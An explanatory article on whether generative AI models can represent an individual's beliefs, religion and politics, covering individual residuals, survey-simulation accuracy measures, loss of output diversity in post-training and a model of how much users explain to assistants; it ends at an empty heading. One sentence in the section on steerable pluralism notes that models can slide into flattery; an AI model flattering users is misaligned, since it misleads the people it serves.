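# Individual Residuals in AI-Generated Content: Whether Models Can Represent a Person's Beliefs, Religion and Politics

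## What an individual residual is and how it is measured

An individual residual is the part of a person's trait, belief or choice that a generative AI model cannot predict from its training or from the information it is given about that person. Generative AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, images or other material by following patterns in huge collections of human work. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, used the term for traits that set people apart but appear in neither a model's parameters nor its instructions. They gave religious beliefs, political views and personal preferences as examples, and argued that models discard such traits.

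In statistics, a residual is what remains after subtracting a prediction from the real value. The idea of an individual residual treats that remainder as a real difference between people rather than an error, and the belief that an average misses may be the one its holder cares about most. This follows Darwin, whose theory of natural selection depends on real differences between individuals. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet instead made the "average man" the main object of social science, which makes any departure from the average a flaw. Xie (2013) retells this history in *Population Heterogeneity and Causal Inference* and calls Quetelet's approach naive.

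### The equation, and a worked example

observed value = value expected from known information + residual

Ruth, an invented person, is 68, votes Republican and goes to Mass every week. A survey asks her whether the United States should admit more refugees, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In this example, people of her age, party and church average 2.5. Ruth answers 6, so her residual is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, which is more than half the width of the scale.

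Ruth has also spent ten years teaching English to refugee families. People who share that history, along with her age, party and church, average 5, so her residual drops to 1. If we then learn that she told a pollster last year that she favoured higher admissions, the expected value might rise to 5.8, leaving a residual of 0.2. Her residual shrinks while her opinion stays the same, because a residual is always relative to some body of information. A claim that a model misses so much of a person therefore means little unless we know what information the model had.

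Residuals shrink on average, but not for every person at every step. Someone who knew only Ruth's age might have expected a 4, leaving a residual of 2. Learning her party and church then moved the estimate further from her actual answer. Across a whole population, the average squared residual cannot grow as information accumulates, provided that each expected value is the true average among people who share that information. This guarantee does not extend to language models. A model may lack the relevant fact, or it may have the fact in its input but fail to use it properly, and a wrong answer alone does not show which.

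Claims about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets", as Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, put it. They break an outcome down roughly as follows:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from better inputs + gain from better-measured outcomes + gain from a better model + chance

Research can in principle capture the three gains, but never chance. Nobody can tell where the gains stop and chance begins, so Yan and Rahal recommend making only tentative claims about how predictable anything is "with current data and technology". Predictability also depends on how the question is framed. For example, a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

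If Ruth would answer 6 today and 3 next month, a model that fails to predict the 6 has missed little about her. Asking people the same question twice helps show how much of a residual reflects the person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) starts from the item mean, which is the average human answer to one question. It splits each person's deviation from that mean into stable signal, which recurs when the person answers again, and noise, which does not. It then splits the stable signal into a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people, and differences on particular questions that this tendency would not reveal, such as liking jazz more and cilantro less than most people do. Ruth's view on refugees is a difference of the second kind.

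Xie and Xie describe human residuals as fixed and meaningful, whereas the leftover variation in a model's output is random. "Fixed" is too strong if it covers every deviation, since some survey answers reflect a bad mood or a misread question. Still, about three fifths of the variation that Ahn and colleagues studied recurred after a typical gap of four weeks, and the contrast with random output remains valid. A developer can make a model's answers more varied by raising the randomness of its word choices, but this might produce the right number of 6s without assigning any of them to Ruth.

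### How information about a person reaches a model

A language model is in effect a formula for predicting the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the constants in the formula, often billions of them. Training adjusts them until the predictions are good, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text the model receives when it answers: the request, the conversation so far, and any information about the user.

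The model's parameters contain a lot of information about how Republicans talk about refugees and what Catholic bishops have written on the subject, but almost none about Ruth, unless she is famous. If the model is given no information about her, it can only produce a generic answer.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of personalisation as fitting a model's output to one person's preferences in content and style. Information about that person can reach the model in three ways.

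The simplest way to give a model information about a person is to include it in the context, which requires no training. This information can be a line of demographics or something far longer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews. However, Ziems and colleagues warn that long personal prompts can be inefficient and lose information, and that short ones based on race or gender risk caricature.

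Stored memory keeps a record of the user outside the model and adds parts of it to the context when they seem relevant. This works only if the right parts are selected. A keyword search could miss a note about "Tuesday English class" when Ruth asks about asylum law, and a new user has no record to search. The record can also be stored as numbers instead of readable text. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) compresses a user's history into a small grid of numbers, which software converts into extra input placed before the request. The model's own parameters stay frozen.

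Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on chosen data. A full copy of the model for every user would be very expensive, so some developers train small add-on modules called adapters instead. According to *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025), adapters contain less than 1% of the parameters. Fine-tuning on one person also takes a lot of data from that person, and the result may fit the quirks of the sample.

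Park and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict a person's survey answers by training it on *other* participants' answers to the same questions. This training teaches the model about the questions and the population, but anything particular to the person being tested still has to come from the context.

### Categories and the people in them

Ruth is a Catholic and a Republican, but people who share her religion and party often differ in what they believe about refugees. A model prompted only with demographics cannot distinguish Ruth from anyone else who fits the same description. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes the same problem in a health survey, where people with identical profiles differed in food preferences, cooking skills and much else.

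The share of variation that a category explains is the variance between the group averages divided by the total variance in the answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, and up to 67% of the variation in model answers. If the 1.5% figure is right, the other 98.5% of the variation in Americans' answers is among people who share a political label.

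A model can misrepresent Ruth by exaggerating the differences between groups or the agreement within one. On abortion and immigration, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models gave a subgroup's majority view far more uniformly than its real members do. Some categories are still informative. In the survey data used for that comparison, 40% of the subgroups had a view on abortion that more than 95% of their members shared. For someone in one of those subgroups, the category is usually enough to predict that view. But the label alone is not enough to tell whether a category settles the question or has little bearing on it.

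### What "represent" can mean

A model might represent Ruth by predicting how she would answer a question. For example, a pollster may want to know what she thinks about refugee admissions without asking her. The model succeeds if it gives the answer she would give.

A model might also write on Ruth's behalf, for example a letter to her congressman. No single text is correct, but the letter has to be one she would sign, and her reasons count as much as her conclusion. A model could correctly put her at 6 on the scale and then argue from labour shortages, when her own case rests on the Gospel of Matthew.

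Ruth might instead ask what her church teaches about migration, or how to raise the subject with her brother. The model is then addressing her rather than speaking on her behalf, and a good reply takes her commitments into account. Ziems and colleagues class this under steerable pluralism, meaning that a model can adjust to one set of values among many. A model can fit its reply to someone's outlook without agreeing with them, but Ziems and colleagues warn that models can slide into flattery. It is also not always clear which preferences to fit. In their example, a student keeps asking for direct answers but wants to learn, and would be better off with hints.

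Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. The tasks also differ in whether the person can do anything about the residual afterwards. Ruth can correct a draft letter so that it reflects her, but she will probably never see the answer that a pollster's model gave in her name.

### Measures, and a table of invented answers

Most available measures concern prediction, because a prediction can be checked against a real answer. The table below shows six invented people, all Republican, Catholic and in their late sixties. Their answers to the refugee question average 2.5, as in the example above. The table also shows their answers two weeks later and two sets of predictions.

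| | Real answer | Two weeks later | Prediction A: 2 for everyone | Prediction B: always one too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Alan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Maria | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joe | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Helen | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Frank | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Exact matches** | | 83% | 67% | 0% |
| **Accuracy by distance** | | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| **Correlation across people** | | 0.97 | undefined | 1.00 |

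Individual accuracy is how closely a simulated answer matches the same person's real one, and researchers compute it in more than one way. For many survey questions Park and colleagues count exact matches. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between real and simulated answers ÷ range of the scale)

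On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

Prediction A scores 0.86 on this formula even though it contains no information about any individual. It is the most-common-answer baseline, which gives every person the most frequent answer to the question. This baseline can outperform language models. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test on people's privacy decisions, it scored 48.8%, while the best language model scored 40.4%. Chen and colleagues' demographic lookup table would also return a 2 for everyone here, because the six people share a profile and the table gives each person the most common answer among people with the same demographics. Prediction A's only large error is on Ruth, and the five easy cases reduce the effect of that error on the score.

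Correlation across people measures something accuracy misses, which is whether the people with higher simulated answers to a question also have higher real ones. Prediction A gives everyone the same answer, so its correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. Prediction B is wrong for every person, yet it ranks them all correctly and has a correlation of 1.00. It captures how Ruth differs from Frank but gets the level of their answers wrong.

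Some studies compute a correlation across *questions* for each person, which can be high just because nearly everyone agrees with certain statements. A correlation across people can also be positive because of party labels alone if the sample includes both Republicans and Democrats. Evidence about residuals therefore requires comparing the model's predictions with predictions from demographics.

The remaining column shows test-retest agreement, or how often people repeat their own answers. Joe moved from 2 to 3, perhaps because he was unsure, misread the scale or changed his mind. A model can't reasonably be expected to match Joe better than Joe does, so studies often divide a model's accuracy by the retest figure. This ratio can make a prediction look better than it is. Prediction A scores 0.86 ÷ 0.97, or 89% as accurate as the people themselves. Similarly, in one real dataset that Ahn and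 colleagues re-examined, predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6% of retest accuracy. A model that captures the stable part of a person's answers well could in principle exceed the retest figure, because the person's earlier answer contains noise of its own.

Many studies of simulated respondents check only whether the overall distribution of answers looks right, without comparing individuals. If Ruth's 6 and Frank's 1 were swapped, the distribution would not change. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found that changing the prompt could improve one of the two, individual agreement or the match to the overall distribution, while worsening the other. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that simulated respondents may reproduce each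 question's distribution while combining their answers in ways that no human respondent does.

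## Predicted incomes and rewritten abstracts: the argument that residuals are discarded

Xie and Xie base their argument on two small demonstrations, neither of which involves a belief. They asked ChatGPT to predict people's incomes and to write abstracts for scientific papers, and varied how much information they gave it. In both tasks, the output varied less than the real incomes and human-written abstracts, and giving ChatGPT more information restored some of the variation.

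### The two demonstrations

The incomes came from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which follows a sample of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Xie and Xie had ChatGPT predict what each of 6,041 respondents earned in 2004. At the lowest level of information, ChatGPT received only a person's age, race and gender. The middle level added occupation, and the highest added the person's income in 1994, 1996, 1998, 2000 and 2002.

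Predictions based only on age, race and gender varied far less than real incomes. People who shared those characteristics got essentially the same figure, and because the people in the sample were close in age, there were only a few dozen combinations. Adding occupation and past income made the predictions vary more, though they still tended towards the average.

An ordinary statistical regression on age, race and gender would also have produced a narrow band of predictions. A predictor that lacks information about why two people's incomes differ makes the smallest squared errors by staying near their group's average. To show that ChatGPT did worse than it had to, Xie and Xie would have needed to compare it with such a regression. They compared only the overall distributions of real and predicted incomes, so we also don't know whether the people ChatGPT placed near the top really earned more.

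For the second demonstration, Xie and Xie drew 2,000 abstracts at random from arXiv, an online repository of scientific papers, and had ChatGPT write new versions. ChatGPT received the paper's subject, its title, a summary of the abstract, or the full abstract with a request to refine it. They then used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to measure how close each abstract was to all the others in its collection, and averaged the results. A higher average means a more repetitive collection.

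The variety of ChatGPT's versions approached that of the originals only when ChatGPT had the full abstract, which left it almost nothing to add. This score, too, describes a whole collection, so it would be the same if ChatGPT had attached every abstract to the wrong paper. The result still matters to a researcher who types in a title and accepts what comes back, because that abstract will probably resemble other people's more than one the researcher wrote alone would.

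### From human variety to likely words

Xie and Xie start from the premise that human variety is unlimited. People differ in their genes, families, neighbourhoods, friends and life events, so two people who matched on any list of characteristics would still differ. A model, however, has a fixed number of parameters and handles a new case by drawing on similar ones, so it treats people as alike wherever its parameters do not distinguish them. The output loses their remaining differences and moves towards the average. Xie and Xie call this a paradox of generative AI and consider the loss of variance inevitable.

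They add that average accuracy is the main objective of these models, and that decoding makes the loss worse. Decoding is the procedure that picks actual words from the model's probabilities. At each step the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score, *z*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / τ)

The symbol τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens with the probabilities it learned in training. Suppose those are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three possible words. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score, which is equivalent to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the three words were answers to a survey question, an opinion with a 10% share would appear about 2% of the time,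 and at a temperature of 0 it would never appear.

Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to *p*. Xie and Xie say developers typically set the temperature between 0 and 1 because this makes the output more stable.

That description is out of date. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter (2026), a service that connects developers to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting. A temperature of 1 does not change the learned probabilities, so if such a model still gives uniform answers, something other than temperature must be the cause.

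Xie and Xie describe the whole process as regression toward the mean, but a low temperature makes the *most common* answer more likely, and that answer can be far from the mean. In a parish where just over half the members answer 1 on refugee admissions and the rest answer 7, the average is a little under 4, which nobody there answered. A low temperature would produce mostly 1s. For opinions, a shift toward the most common answer seems more likely than a shift toward the mean, and it would explain why models repeat a subgroup's majority view on abortion and immigration so uniformly. Li (2025) attributes that uniformity to models prioritising the most common response, and calls this the "accuracy-optimization hypothesis".

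### Religion, politics and identity

Xie and Xie argue that when models discard residuals, societies may lose ideas and minority perspectives, stereotypes of groups may be reinforced, and individuals lose whatever sets them apart from the group average. They call religious beliefs, political views and personal preferences "inherently individualistic" and say that models may not fully capture them. They describe the result as a systematic indifference to the person. They suggest that the opinions of people who keep reading such output may drift towards it over time, while other people may find it unsatisfying and stop using AI to write.

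All of this is conjecture, and most of it is worded that way. The income and abstract results make it plausible that a model with little information about a person will miss their religion or politics, but they cannot show how much it misses, let alone that anyone's identity erodes.

A model can discard a trait only if the trait appears in its parameters or its prompt. If nobody has told ChatGPT that Ruth wants the country to admit more refugees, her opinion is absent rather than discarded. A model does discard information when later training suppresses variety that was present in the training data, or when the prompt mentions her opinion and the model doesn't use it. The fix depends on whether the information was missing, suppressed by later training or ignored in the prompt.

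The journal version, accepted by the *Chinese Journal of Sociology* under the new title *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026), moves some way towards this distinction. Both demonstrations and the passage on identity are nearly unchanged, but the preprint contrasted infinite human variety with a finite number of parameters, while the journal version contrasts it with finite training data. It also drops a sentence saying that simplification limits the variance a model can represent, though it still calls variance reduction an inevitable outcome of limited capacity. The change is an improvement, because a model with billions of parameters has plenty of room for Ruth's opinion on refugees but has no text in which she states it.

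### Why restored variety is not a recovered person

A limited number of parameters does not force a model to give uniform answers. A bell curve has only two parameters, a mean and a variance, and a computer can draw endlessly varied numbers from it. But nothing in the curve indicates which number belongs to Ruth. The law of total variance helps to keep these two things apart:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

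Or, in symbols:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *c*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *c*)]

Here *Y* is the outcome, such as an income or a survey answer, *c* is the information about the person, and E means an average.

Suppose two groups of equal size average 40 and 60 on some scale, with a variance of 100 inside each group. Each group's average is 10 away from the overall average of 50, so the variance between the groups is 10², or 100, and the total variance is 200. A model that gives everyone their group's average reproduces only the variance between the groups, which is half the total.

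The obvious repair is to add randomness. Instead of the average, the model could give each person a random draw from their group's distribution. That restores the full 200, but it makes the predictions worse:

| What the model gives each person | Variance of the output | Correlation with the real people | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their group's average | 100 | 0.71 | 100 |
| A random draw from their group | 200 | 0.50 | 200 |
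| The average of people who also share one more relevant fact | 150 | 0.87 | 50 |

A random draw shares only group membership with the real person, so the covariance is 100 for both the group averages and the random draws. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 100 ÷ (10 × 14.1), or 0.71, for the averages and 100 ÷ (14.1 × 14.1), or 0.50, for the draws.

The last row of the table assumes a new fact that explains half of the variance within each group, as Ruth's years of teaching might. Variance and correlation now both rise. Evidence that a model has recovered individual differences should show both increases, because a random number generator could increase the variance by itself.

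Xie and Xie use the same law to explain why detailed prompts restore variety. They argue that more specific contexts push the average outputs further apart and only slightly reduce the variation within each context, so the total variance rises. This fits a model that gives nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, because such a model has almost no variation within a context to lose. But the law itself does not imply that the total will rise. In the real population, dividing people into finer groups moves variance from "within" to "between" and leaves the total at 200. A model that sampled faithfully from the population would also have a total variance of 200 before it had any information about anyone. So if a model's output becomes more varied as prompts become more detailed, it was too uniform to begin with.

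### How later training narrows the output

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, roughly rewards faithful sampling. The model learns to predict the next word of existing texts, and the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If three words follow a phrase 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.90, when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sharpened probabilities from the temperature example would raise the average penalty to 1.02. If the model put all its probability on the most common word, the penalty would be infinite as soon as one of the others appeared.

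Average accuracy is therefore a poor description of pretraining, which penalizes a model for dropping rare answers. Xie and Xie themselves write that training makes the model's probabilities approximate the observed distribution. Their point about average accuracy applies better to post-training. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues texts, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it on which of two answers is better, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

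In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 family of open models through these stages. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, where 0 is no difference. The average fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for a version trained to reason before answering and 0.11 for an ordinary assistant. All the models ran at the same temperature, so the drop came from training. The range of vocabulary held steady or grew, so the finished models were making the same points in different words.

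Some of that loss is welcome. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers on one programming test, less than a tenth of the loss remained, so most of what had disappeared was error. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The reasoning model's loss on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, was among the steepest, at 78%. Removing errors does little to justify the loss there, since the range of opinion on refugee admissions is not a set of mistakes. However, the measure shows only that answers have converged, not whose perspective went missing.

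A simpler experiment shows how far the narrowing can go. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it mostly returned 37.

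Raising the temperature does not solve this. On some of their tasks, the scores of the top two options differed by more than 14. Under the softmax formula, getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would require a τ close to 17, but OpenAI's software accepts at most 2. Yet when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave the right percentages. The information had survived post-training, and the model failed only when it had to produce one answer at a time.

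They also checked whether post-training was responsible or whether any additional training would have the same effect. In the Olmo 2 family, the gap between the requested and the actual distribution grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. But a Qwen 2.5 model that was trained on trillions of additional tokens of code and other text without instructions sampled about as well as before. All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested already failed on the tasks with five unequal options, so post-training makes an existing weakness much worse.

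Opinion surveys show the same difference between base and post-trained models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economic issues from the Pew Research Center. The models answered as interviewees, in free text, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The base models came closer to the real spread of opinion in every comparison, even though the post-trained ones ran at a high temperature of 1.5. The base models were still not good simulators, since on one of the two error measures they beat a uniform guess across the four options in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

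For someone like Ruth, the results on group differences matter more. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. In terms of the law of total variance, post-training can remove variance within groups and add false variance between them. These errors compound for a person who departs from the party line, but a check on total variance alone might miss them because they partly cancel out in the total.

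The effect also depends on how much people agree on a question. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agreed. A model that concentrates on one answer loses little accuracy when almost everyone gives that answer.

### More parameters, less variety

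If a shortage of parameters caused the narrowing, larger models should show less of it. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested this on stories from two model families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They classified each story by features such as its setting, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, which gives the capacity argument some support. But after post-training, larger models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

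Springer and colleagues' explanation is that a larger model fits the post-training examples more closely, and those examples cover a narrow range. Adding more examples made the stories even more alike. But a model can be trained as an assistant without narrowing this much. Springer and colleagues also trained models to write a short plan of the content before writing the text, and kept post-training from changing how the models chose their plans. On the story test, this closed about 85% of the gap between a standard post-trained model and its base model. Such a method restores a range of stories or opinions, but connecting any of them to a particular person requires information about that person.

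### What context can and cannot supply

The most direct answer to Xie and Xie's argument is that a prompt can contain information the model's parameters lack. Their own results support this, since five earlier incomes reveal a good deal about a person's next one, and a full abstract contains nearly everything its author wanted to convey. Richer information also helped in later experiments with long interviews and survey histories.

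But the model also has to use the information, and post-training seems to weaken this ability. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tested how well models adjust their predictions to examples in the prompt, such as one person's earlier answers. Instruction-tuned models did this poorly, and base models were very hard to beat. The paper also tested spectrum tuning, an alternative form of post-training. Measured by the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses, models trained this way matched or beat the base models in all 15 multiple-choice comparisons, though in two they picked the right answer less often. So an assistant may do badly with a description of Ruth even though its base model could have used it well.

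Whether repeating an answer counts as a failure depends on whether the context describes a person or a group. When Jang and colleagues paired invented respondents with survey questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the pairs. A model that had a particular person's opinion should give the same answer each time. But each invented respondent was a list of six demographic facts, which fits many people who disagree with one another, so the answers should have varied.

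As a partial remedy for such surveys, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call, which brought the overall results 21% closer to the real ones. This helps a pollster who needs only the totals. For the individual, it resembles the random draw in the table above, because the order of the options has nothing to do with what Ruth believes.

### Residuals that no data could predict

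Some of what a model misses about people may be impossible to predict. The best-known evidence comes from a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), in which 160 teams used data from a study of American children born around 2000 to predict six outcomes. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. To predict school grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best model reached an R² of 0.19, where 0 means doing no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction.

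Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = variance among people with identical data + error in estimating those people's average

They call the variance among people with identical data "irreducible error", because no algorithm can remove it. It is the "within groups" term from the law of total variance. They call the rest of the prediction error "learning error", which more cases or a better method could reduce. Asking more questions about each family would not reliably help, because the extra facts shrink the irreducible error but also divide the sample into smaller groups, whose averages are harder to learn.

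The interviews show some possible sources of irreducible error. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy Lundberg and colleagues call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he played video games. Nobody could have recorded this when he was nine. Lola did better than predicted. An elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt helped raise her, and the survey had not captured how much they mattered. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

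So even "irreducible" error includes things that a better question would have revealed, as Yan and Rahal argue against Lundberg and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about what "irreducible" means, since Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a fixed set of data and agree that changing the task can reduce it.

The comparison with life outcomes is too pessimistic for beliefs. Charles's bad term had not happened when the data collection ended, whereas Ruth already has an opinion about refugees and could state it. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, or where an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide. Both conditions often hold for a settled religious or political belief. They hold less well for an opinion Ruth has not formed yet, such as her view of a bill that Congress will debate next year, where part of the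 residual may depend on a sermon she has yet to hear.

### The proposed remedies

Xie and Xie propose that AI companies train on more comprehensive data, let users adapt models to their own politics and religion, and warn users that different people may get similar output for the same task. They also propose that users write more specific prompts and rely less on AI.

Broader training data would help with beliefs that rarely appear in the current data, such as those of a small denomination that publishes little in English. It would not help Ruth, because much has already been written about her church and party. She needs personalisation or a specific prompt, and to write that prompt she has to realise that the model lacks something about her and decide that it is worth typing out.

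In later experiments, much of the narrowing occurs during post-training, but Xie and Xie suggest no change to that stage apart from personalisation. *Spectrum Tuning* and the work of Springer and colleagues suggest that developers could preserve more variety there. *Spectrum Tuning* is more relevant to individual residuals because it also improves how a model responds to the examples it receives. Users cannot make up for poor post-training by raising the temperature, and on some current models they cannot change it.

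## Writing with an assistant: what users leave unsaid

A specific prompt can supply what a model lacks about a person, but someone has to write it. Ruth could give an assistant a one-line request for a letter to her congressman, or spend twenty minutes explaining her classes, her church and her reasons. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Users in their model lose some of their individuality because explaining takes effort, even though the assistant makes no mistakes and they know exactly how it works.

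### The user's decision and the assistant's inference

The model represents a user's preference about a piece of writing as one number, such as the political leaning of a news article. Preferences follow a bell curve across the population, which the assistant has learned in training. Users can accept the default output, which is the population average, or explain what they want, or write without help. Writing without help takes a fixed amount of effort and, by definition, produces exactly what the user wants.

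Explaining sends the assistant a signal, which is the user's true preference plus random error. The signal stands for the whole exchange, including prompts, follow-up questions and edits, and more effort makes the error smaller. The user picks the amount of effort that minimises

expected loss = average squared mismatch + λ × information shared

Here λ is the penalty for conveying one unit of information. If *V* is the variance of preferences in the population and *N* is the variance of the error, the information shared is ½ ln(1 + *V*/*N*). This grows without limit as *N* approaches zero, so no user ever explains themselves completely.

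The assistant does not take the signal at face value. Unusual preferences are rare, so an unusual signal is likely to be partly error, and the best guess lies somewhere between the signal and the average:

output = *k* × signal + (1 − *k*) × population average, where *k* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *N*)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It minimises the average squared mismatch across everyone who might have sent that signal, but increases the mismatch for people who really are unusual.

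### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Preferences have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and Ruth's preference is 2. If the error in her signal also has a variance of 1, then *k* is ½ and her output averages 1. If she explains herself more carefully and the error variance falls to 0.25, then *k* is 0.8, her output averages 1.6, and the average squared mismatch falls from 1.25 to 0.32.

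An assistant that already knew Ruth's age, party and church would start from the average answer for people like her, which is 2.5 on the seven-point refugee scale. Her own answer is 6. If *k* is ½, her letter would on average express a position of 4.25 and lose half of her individual residual.

In the next table, each user chooses how much to explain. The table uses Castro and colleagues' formula for the best choice, with λ set to 1 and the cost of writing unaided set to 1.2.

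| Distance from average | Best choice | Average output | Squared mismatch | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Explain a little | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Explain more | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Write unaided | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Total loss rises with distance from the average, so the most unusual users benefit least from the assistant. They also have the most reason to explain themselves or write unaided, since accepting the default would give the user at 3 a squared mismatch of 9. Their loss is therefore mainly effort, and their finished text is either fairly faithful to their preferences or entirely their own. The user at 0.8, for whom the default is just good enough to keep, has the largest mismatch in the table. Castro and colleagues prove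 that, in general, the people whose output strays furthest from their preference are those between the most typical and the most unusual.

### Variety across users, and the next round of training

Suppose everyone in the example explained themselves with an error variance of 1. The outputs would have a variance of 0.5, half that of the preferences. Half of that remaining variance would reflect real differences between people, and the rest would come from misunderstanding. With an error variance of 0.25, the outputs would have a variance of 0.8, of which 0.64 would reflect real differences.

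Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the assistant, outputs always vary less than users' preferences, and the gap widens as explaining those preferences takes more effort. Anything that makes explaining easier, such as a stored user profile, therefore preserves variety. The option of writing unaided also preserves it, because the most unusual users stop using an assistant that is too hard to steer.

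The default may also be off-centre. If it leans slightly to the right, a left-leaning journalist has to explain more and a right-leaning one less. These effects nearly cancel out, so users as a whole are hardly worse off and may not notice, but what they publish still moves to the right. *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (Kellogg Insight, 2023), an article from Martin's business school, gives the example of choosing whether to call an event a "protest" or a "riot". In it, Martin suggests that assistants should offer two sharply different versions and let the user choose, which takes little effort and reveals a preference the user would not have typed out.

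The loss can compound if the outputs become training data. In the illustration, an assistant trained on the first round of outputs would use 0.5 as the variance of preferences. If Ruth explained herself as well as before, *k* would be ⅓ and her output would average 0.67 instead of 1. After one more round it would average 0.36. In Castro and colleagues' full model, users respond by explaining more, but each extra bit of precision takes more effort than the last, so they only partly make up for the change.

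The long-run outcome depends on the people with the most unusual preferences. If preferences have a limited range and everyone must use the assistant, all outputs eventually become identical. If there are always a few people with more extreme preferences, outputs never become identical in a finite number of rounds, though variety may still shrink towards zero. If people can write without the assistant, variety never falls below a certain level. The most unusual users stop using the assistant, their own writing enters the next training set, and the assistant becomes useful to them again. In the simulations, variety fell and recovered in cycles as a result.

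In another simulation, Castro and colleagues mixed human writing into each round of training. The variance of outputs settled at 0.57 when 1% of the data came from the most unusual people, but at 0.05 when 50% came from people near the average. This simulation is a harsh case because, apart from that human writing, each new assistant learns only from the previous round's outputs. They cite earlier work in which models did not collapse when developers added AI text to the original human data instead of replacing that data.

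### How much real writers explain and correct

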